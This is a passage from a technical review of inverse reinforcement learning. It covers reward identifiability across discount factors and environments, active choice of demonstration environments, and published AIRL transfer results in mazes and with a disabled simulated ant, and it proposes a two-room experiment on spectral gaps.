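This is 0.9c for γ₂ = 0.9, 0.5c for γ₂ = 0.98, and 0.09c for γ₂ = 0.989. A modest change in γ is enough if it changes the effective horizon substantially. For example, going from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the horizon.

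The method also has the weaknesses of the state-only assumption. On a chessboard that wraps around, neither expert reveals the extra reward on black squares, and on a walled grid only bumps into walls reveal it. The ambiguity on the wrap-around board is harmless if only the discount factor changes. The paper proves that two experts with different discount factors are enough to predict a third with any discount factor if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that taking that action before or after any other gives the same result. On the wrap-around board, left then up always leads to the same square as up then left. Walls break this rule at the edges, but the predictions were still correct in the paper's gridworld test.

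People who do the same job often plan over different horizons. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of doctors, some of whom take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. The observer doesn't know the doctors' discount factors. They prove that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors for two experts, either no reward explains both or exactly one does, up to a constant. That reward may be wrong, so finding a unique answer is not evidence that it is correct. Adding experts helps, because with more than two, Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit.

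### Two winds

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the angle in a windy gridworld with 36 cells and four actions. With probability β, the wind pushes the agent one cell beyond where its action would take it. One expert had a north wind and the other an east wind, both with the same β of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Unlike a moved door, the wind affects moves all over the grid, and the second principal angle grows with β.

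The experimenters drew ten rewards at random, each worth +1 or −1 on ten state-action pairs and zero elsewhere. For each reward and wind strength, they generated between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each and fitted a reward to them with 30,000 steps of gradient descent. They then trained agents on the fitted reward in two new environments. One had a south wind of strength 1. The other had no wind but rotated the controls a quarter turn clockwise, so that "right" moved the agent down.

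In both, the loss was smaller when the angle between the experts' environments was larger, and the effect was stronger with the rotated controls. The distance between the learned and true rewards also shrank as the angle and the number of demonstrations increased. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's random initial reward. The theory predicts this, because gradient descent hardly moves in directions that neither expert's behaviour determines, so any shaping in the initial reward remains.

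The experiment supports the claim that the two environments need to differ in the right way. It provides little evidence about slow mixing, since the grid was small and open and its layout stayed the same. It also shows that the approach can require a lot of data, as the largest data sets contained 100 million steps for a reward with 144 entries.

### Choosing which environments to watch

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to rearrange, the observer can choose where to watch the expert next. Villin and colleagues make this choice using the information matrix, the curvature that measures how precisely behaviour determines each direction of the reward. Their bound on the loss in a target environment grows with the ratio of the target's information to the information already gathered. They request the next demonstration in the available environment with the highest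 ratio, where the current reward might fail worst.

The calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, because the information depends on how the expert behaves. The method therefore starts with a warm-up that takes the environments in turn (round-robin). After the warm-up, the largest loss in any available environment falls in proportion to d*·d_U/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Here N is the total number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of reward directions that at least one environment can reveal, and d* is the effective dimension. For round-robin, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U, so active choice has the better guarantee only when there are more environments than identifiable directions.

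In the first experiments, Villin and colleagues produced four kinds of environment set by controlling the principal angles between environments. Each set contained ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten had the same shaping terms, every method did about equally well, including methods that only copied the expert. As the environments became more diverse, methods that used demonstrations from only one environment stopped improving. When the environments were all about equally different, the active rule chose almost the same ones as round-robin. When some were much more isolated than others, it concentrated on the most isolated one and on about five whose rewards transferred well to the rest.

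After 100 demonstrations, the experimenters tested the results in 1,000 environments that no method had seen. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs:

| Method | Training environments equally different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
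| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Robust imitation (RIME), many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL), one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When the environments differ equally, almost all the benefit comes from watching the expert in more than one. Round-robin cuts the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active choice lowers it by only another 0.29. When the environments differ unevenly, round-robin cuts the loss by just a fifth, while active choice without a warm-up cuts it nearly in half. In both columns, a reward learned in a single environment does worse than copying the expert's actions. People usually infer a reward because it should apply elsewhere, but here that held only after the observer had seen the expert in several environments.

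The earlier method in the table comes from a 2024 paper by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis. It looks for the environment in which the current estimate is likely to perform worst, and in the original tests this beat choosing environments at random. But the method has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations, and it takes much more computation to choose an environment than the new method does. By round 50, with 100 environments to choose from, it solves on the order of 5,000 planning problems to make one choice, while the new method reuses policies it has already computed. The new method also had lower losses in both columns, although the earlier method beat round-robin when the environments differed unevenly.

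The second set of experiments used 100 mazes with 49 states and randomly placed walls. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and three goals had random rewards between 0 and 1. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60. The active rule often chose unsolvable mazes, which help because each one rules out many possible shaping terms at once. Demonstrations in other mazes can then determine the value of the goals.

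The guarantee doesn't apply to the version that did best in the table and in the mazes. In practice the required length of the warm-up can't be computed, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for it. The theory requires far more. With λ = 1, ten-step episodes, 80 directions of the reward that behaviour can reveal, 95% confidence and one demonstration per round, the stated condition takes more than ten million rounds to satisfy. The random environments were also outside the range where the bound favours active choice, since each set had ten members and roughly 80 or more identifiable directions. Villin and colleagues suggest that the rule may work early on because it naturally starts with environments that reveal directions not yet covered, but they haven't proved this. The expert in these tests was also simulated and soft-optimal, with a known λ.

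Even a good selection rule is limited by the environments available. For a target outside the set, the bound has a second term, which more demonstrations can't reduce. It measures how much behaviour in the target depends on directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. Randomly placed walls keep this term small for other random mazes, because they change which cells connect. If every available maze had its rooms joined by the same door, the room function would remain in this term whichever mazes the observer chose. The observer can identify the directions an environment leaves undetermined before collecting any demonstrations, because they don't depend on the true reward. The observer only needs to know the transition laws and compute the information matrix for an agent that acts at random.

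## Do the failures seen in experiments follow the prediction?

If slow mixing causes poor transfer, the loss after a change of environment should grow as the spectral gap of the expert's chain shrinks. A fair comparison has to hold the number of states, the data and the learning algorithm fixed, because each of these also affects transfer. The learned reward should give whole rooms the wrong value, with an error that is nearly constant on each side of a passage. Since a nearly unidentified reward still fits the behaviour, an agent trained on it should do well in the original environment and badly only after the change.

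Researchers have tested transfer in mazes and with simulated robots since 2017, but to answer other questions. The main studies report total rewards but no spectral gap or mixing time. Zhang and colleagues computed singular values for random matrices, not for the mazes in which they tested transfer. These results are therefore not enough to plot the loss against the gap, but they do show in which environments transfer failed and which changes made it succeed.

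### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Most of these experiments use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. It trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator looks at single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the expert and not from a learning agent. The agent's policy π tries to make its steps indistinguishable from the expert's. The discriminator's estimate must have the form

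D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) ), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The agent's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). Once the agent matches the expert, the discriminator's optimal output is always 1/2, so f equals log π(a | s). If moves always succeed and behaviour identifies the state-only reward, then g is the true reward and h is the value function, each up to a constant. The observer discards h and trains a new agent on g in the new environment. If g may also depend on the action, h can be any function of the state, and g then includes the shaping needed to compensate.

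Fu and colleagues began with randomly drawn environments of 16 states and four actions, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for any action in one state. A state-only g matched the true reward and gave optimal behaviour under a new transition law, but an action-dependent g did only marginally better there than acting at random. Dense random matrices of this size have a spectral gap of roughly 0.5 or more, so if these were dense, slow mixing did not contribute to the failure.

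In Fu and colleagues' maze test, where the wall moved after training, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. An older adversarial method scored about −41 whether or not its reward was restricted to states, worse than the −29.9 of a policy copied directly from the training maze. Fu and colleagues report that the older method had trouble learning even the original task, which would explain why the restriction didn't help.

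In the other test, a four-legged robot called an ant learned to run and then had to move with two shrunken, disabled front legs. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5. State-only AIRL scored 130.3, or 41% of that, and the alternatives did not move forward.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests with five random seeds and added a method of their own, EAIRL:

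| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze, wall moved | Ant, front legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| AIRL | state | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL | state and action | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| EAIRL | state and action | −7.01 | 348.4 |

In the maze, letting AIRL's reward depend on the action makes its shortfall more than four times as large. The moved-door mechanism, which doesn't require a narrow passage, predicts this. With the ant, state-only AIRL reaches 41% of the true-reward score. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to the true reward's penalty for forceful movements, which a state-only reward can't express. Without the penalty, their ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. More data wouldn't fix this failure, because it comes from the class of rewards the observer allowed.

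EAIRL's success is harder to explain. Instead of leaving h free, it trains h separately to approximate "empowerment", which measures how much the agent's actions influence its next state. At the ideal optimum, the learned reward would then be log π(a | s) + h(s) − γh(s′), which is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when v is the empowerment. It would equal the true reward, up to a constant, only if empowerment differed from the true value function by a constant. Empowerment is a poor guide to how far away the goal is, so the theory gives no reason to expect this reward to work after the wall moves. Perhaps training stopped short of the ideal optimum, at a reward that happened to transfer well.

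### Later attempts

Several teams found that AIRL transferred worse than these results suggested. *f-IRL* (2020), which introduces a method that matches how often the expert visits each state, used Fu and colleagues' code for the ant but "couldn't match the performance" reported for AIRL. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL scored 134.3 after one of the ant's legs was shortened and −11.6 after all of them doubled in length.

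Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, ran similar tests with 1 million steps of training in their standard benchmarks. Their method, OPIRL, reuses old experience so that it needs fewer interactions with the environment. DAC, the last method in the table, learns no reward, so they moved its policy to the new environment unchanged.

| Method | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, legs doubled in length | Ant, front legs shortened |
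|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.4 | 5,419 | 730 |
| OPIRL | −14.4 | 2,024 | 622 |
| AIRL | −44.4 | −43 | −9 |
| f-IRL | −120.0 | 554 | 463 |
| DAC, copied policy | −32.1 | −4 | −39 |

AIRL's score of −44.4 is far below the −8.07 that Qureshi and colleagues got from its state-only version, although the two mazes are almost the same. The spectral gap could differ somewhat, since it depends on the expert as well as the maze, but a simpler explanation is that AIRL learned too little before the transfer. Even on the ordinary ant, it scored only −44 with one demonstration and 22 with 16, against 4,875 for the expert. Hoshino and colleagues blame too few interactions and poorly reconstructed rewards. If AIRL learned just as little in the source environments of the transfer tests, we can't infer anything about near-ambiguity from its failures, because even a nearly unidentified reward would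 have reproduced the expert's behaviour in those environments. Hoshino and colleagues also describe AIRL's reward as a function of state and action, so shaping may have contributed to its low score in the maze.

The f-IRL result on the long-legged ant fits the expected pattern better. With one demonstration, f-IRL reached 66% of the expert's score on the ordinary ant, but only 10% of the true-reward score after the legs doubled in length. However, a room function is unlikely to explain this failure to transfer, because an ant running on open ground has no rooms or door.

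Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old steps and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The learned reward depended only on the state, and each test used ten random seeds. The agent learned to run like the expert on the intact ant, but the learned reward failed once two legs were disabled. SAC could learn the task with the true reward, averaging 1,089 on the disabled ant. Arnob suspects that the proportions of the ant's body made relearning easier for Fu and colleagues, and calls for tests with other body shapes.

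In the maze, the same method reached the goal after the wall moved, but its scores varied a lot between runs, as they had in the original maze. Arnob then started training in the new maze by letting an already trained agent walk for up to 100 steps before the learner took over. This improved the scores and made them vary less. The learned reward was the same, so part of the problem had been poor exploration, because the learner started from its old policy, which rarely tried anything new.

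*BC-IRL* (2023) explains the failures differently. It finds that earlier methods overfit by assigning high reward to the neighbourhood of the demonstrations, and it proposes adjusting the reward until a policy trained on it matches the expert. In hard generalisation tests, this approach achieved more than twice the success rate of the older methods. An overfitted reward is unreliable in states the expert seldom visited, whether or not a bottleneck separates those states from the rest.

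### Changing only the algorithms

Zhang and colleagues blame such failures on the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. They cite examples of poor transfer in work by Arnob, by Hoshino and colleagues, and by Xu, Gao and Hsu in a 2022 paper on receding-horizon inverse reinforcement learning. AIRL needs a reinforcement learning algorithm twice, first to train the agent that competes with the discriminator and then to train a new agent on the finished reward. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC in each role with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from steps taken by the current policy.

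They tested all four combinations on five transfers, with five random seeds each. Three transfers were between mazes: from the original maze to one with the barrier on the other side, from the original maze to a more complicated one called Multi, and from a maze called Double to Multi. In the other two, the ant had disabled legs or legs twice the normal length. In all five transfers, using PPO to learn the reward and SAC to reuse it gave scores close to those of an agent trained by SAC on the true reward. The results appear only as learning curves.

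The combinations separate two kinds of failure:

| Algorithm for learning the reward | Algorithm for reusing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | SAC | close to the true reward in all five transfers |
| PPO | PPO | competitive only when the barrier changed sides |
| SAC | SAC | poor |
| SAC | PPO | poor |

The first two rows differ only in how the new agent learned, so the results in the second row are weaker because the agent failed to optimise the reward in the target. The first and third rows use the same algorithm in the target, so the fault there is in the learned reward. The mazes and ants are the same in both comparisons, and PPO recovered a good reward, so their structure can't have made the reward unrecoverable.

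Other details of the experiment also count against the hypothesis. The second and third transfers have the same target but different source mazes, and the best combination did about equally well in both. If the source's structure strongly affected how well AIRL could recover the reward, the results should have differed. This is only weak evidence, because nobody measured how much the gap differed between the two sources. Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the demonstration set between 10,000 and 1,000,000 and found that transfer remained good. With a hundredth of the data, standard errors should be about ten times larger, so a nearly unidentified direction that mattered for the target would probably have made transfer worse at the smaller size.

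Training length mattered more. In an earlier paper on the same five transfers, Zhang and colleagues report that the maze reward was ready after 4 million steps, but the ant reward was still changing at that point and needed about 9 million. They tested six versions of each reward from the last million steps of training, and all of them transferred well. Hoshino and colleagues trained AIRL for 1 million steps, which looks very short by comparison, although different algorithms need different amounts of training.

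### Why would the algorithm matter?

The two papers by Zhang and colleagues explain the same pattern in different ways, and neither explanation is convincing. The earlier one blames SAC's entropy bonus. If α is the size of the bonus, Zhang and colleagues derive that AIRL with SAC learns

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γα E[log π(a′ | s′)].

The last term depends on the policy and therefore on the source environment, so it would make the reward transfer badly. But the derivation assumes that the expert maximises reward without an entropy bonus while the learner includes one. If both have the same bonus, the entropy term appears in both Q-functions and cancels. The experts in the same paper's imitation tests were SAC agents, which do have a bonus.

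PPO doesn't avoid the entropy bonus either. The agent's reward in AIRL is f − log π(a | s), and the average of −log π is the entropy, so every algorithm that maximises this reward gets the bonus. SAC adds a second one. An agent with too large a bonus acts more randomly than the expert, and the discriminator may then distort the reward to compensate. This account fits one of Arnob's comparisons, in which imitation with SAC was much better when the agent received g(s) alone instead of f − log π(a | s). However, this change removed the shaping term as well as the extra bonus, and the comparison used one environment and one seed. Arnob's transfer tests used the better version and still had the problems described above, so counting the bonus twice can't be the whole explanation.

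In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to variance. An algorithm that learns from old steps can correct for changes in the policy since then by weighting each step by π(a | s)/π_b(a | s), where π is the current policy and π_b is the policy that took the step. These weights average 1 but vary, which makes the updates noisier. They say PPO needs no such weights because π and π_b are the same. This argument is sound for algorithms that use the weights, but the update rule that Arnob gives for SAC doesn't include them, so the argument doesn't apply to the algorithm in the experiment.

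There is therefore good evidence that the algorithm matters, but the reason is unknown. Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL imitated the expert faster and better with SAC than with PPO on four standard robot tasks, so the reason isn't simply that SAC learns badly. If the same was true in the mazes, SAC's rewards led to good behaviour in the source and poor behaviour in the target, which is the pattern that near-ambiguity should produce. The environment may leave some directions of the reward loosely determined, and the algorithm may control how far the learned reward drifts along them. The experiment can't exclude this version of the hypothesis because it never varied the gap.

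### Weighing the explanations

Shaping is the best-supported explanation for failures of rewards that may depend on actions. Fu and colleagues and Qureshi and colleagues each compared classes of rewards within a single study and found a large difference, and in the maze the agents failed by taking the old path. The same failure occurred in random environments with no passages. But the theory implies only that demonstrations don't rule out harmful shaping, so an algorithm may still arrive at a harmless reward. This is consistent with the results for EAIRL and OPIRL, whose action-dependent rewards worked fairly well after the wall moved.

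Shaping doesn't explain why state-only rewards failed. The most likely cause is poor training, since sometimes the algorithm had not learned the original task, and sometimes a different algorithm recovered a good reward from the same environment. Poor optimisation in the target environment adds to the problem, and it can go unnoticed because it also lowers the score of the true reward. With that reward, Fu and colleagues reached 315.5 on the disabled ant using an older relative of PPO, while Arnob reached 1,089 with SAC. The 41% that state-only AIRL achieved in 2017 is therefore relative to a rather low score. Zhang and colleagues' success with the disabled ant also suggests that the missing penalty for forceful movements mattered less than Qureshi and colleagues thought.

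Coverage probably matters most for the ants. A healthy expert seldom shows what to do in the postures that a disabled ant adopts, so the learned reward has to extrapolate. The good results with 10,000 demonstration steps suggest that extrapolating isn't always a serious problem. No study compares demonstrations with and without these postures.

All of the failures can be explained without a small spectral gap. Fu and colleagues mapped the learned state-only reward for only one maze, and they saw little shaping there. An error shaped like a room function would have made one side of the wall look better than the other. But the hypothesis hasn't had a hard test. An expert in the point maze passes the wall in every episode. If it takes 20 steps to do so and spends at least as long on the far side, it leaves the near side at a rate of 1/20 per step, which is not much of a bottleneck.

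Comparing gaps between these simulations would also require care, because the gap is measured per step. Halving the simulator's time step roughly halves the gap without changing the maze. The designer would normally bring γ closer to 1 at the same time, so it is better to compare the ratio of the gap to 1 − γ.

### A decisive test

A direct test could use two rooms of 10 × 10 cells joined by a door, with a state-only reward that is θ higher per step in the right-hand room. Widening the door from one cell until no wall is left raises a random walker's gap only from about 0.0020 to 0.0062. Making the door sticky, so that attempts to go through can fail, gives a wider range. The gap falls to about 0.0004 if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and to about 0.00005 if the probability is 0.01. The test should vary both width and stickiness, since they could affect the reward differently.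 The agent should also have a "wait" action, so that errors in the chessboard pattern don't dominate the results. Adding this action multiplies all the random walker's gaps by 0.8.

The number of visits has to stay fixed. In an ordinary record, a narrow door also reduces the number of decisions observed there, which confounds coverage with the effect of the matrix. Sampling the expert's action equally often in every cell keeps that number the same however easily the agent gets through the door.

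With this control, the competing predictions are opposite. The new agent always works in the same target, where it reaches the door with probability 0.01 per step. The door calculation gives the following results for 10,000 observed decisions at the door, with γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and θ close to zero.

| Gap in the source | Information per door decision | Standard error of θ | Loss in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
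| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 0.0022 | 0.0015 |
| 0.01 | 619 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 2,029 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

By this calculation, the loss falls as the source gets closer to singular, whereas it should rise if near-singularity itself makes the reward hard to determine. The two-room grid is more complicated than the model behind the table, so the exact numbers would differ, but this comparison depends on the direction of the trend.

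For each door, the experimenter should report the gap, the loss after the door moves and the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. Villin and colleagues use this eigenvalue, restricted to directions that behaviour can identify, to measure the information about the least-known part of the reward. Its eigenvector is just as important, because it shows whether that part resembles a room function or something unrelated, such as a chessboard. Every door should be tested with the same target, because the target's own bottleneck affects how much loss an error causes.

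The test also needs a larger reward difference. With θ = 0.1, the information per door decision rises from 0.96 at a gap of 0.5 to 17 at 0.01, then falls back to about 1 at 0.001, because the expert's choices become too predictable. An experimenter who tried only large rewards and narrow doors would see the loss grow as the gap shrank and might attribute it to the matrix. Repeating the test with action-dependent rewards would check the effect of shaping, which should remain even when the door is wide and opens every time.

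These grids are small enough to compute the best-fitting reward and the new agent's policy almost exactly, which removes training noise. The experimenter could repeat the experiment with AIRL, using PPO and SAC in the four combinations that Zhang and colleagues tried. If the loss grows as the gap shrinks in these noisier runs but not in the near-exact ones, a bottleneck harms transfer by making training errors worse, even though the demonstrations contain enough information about the reward.
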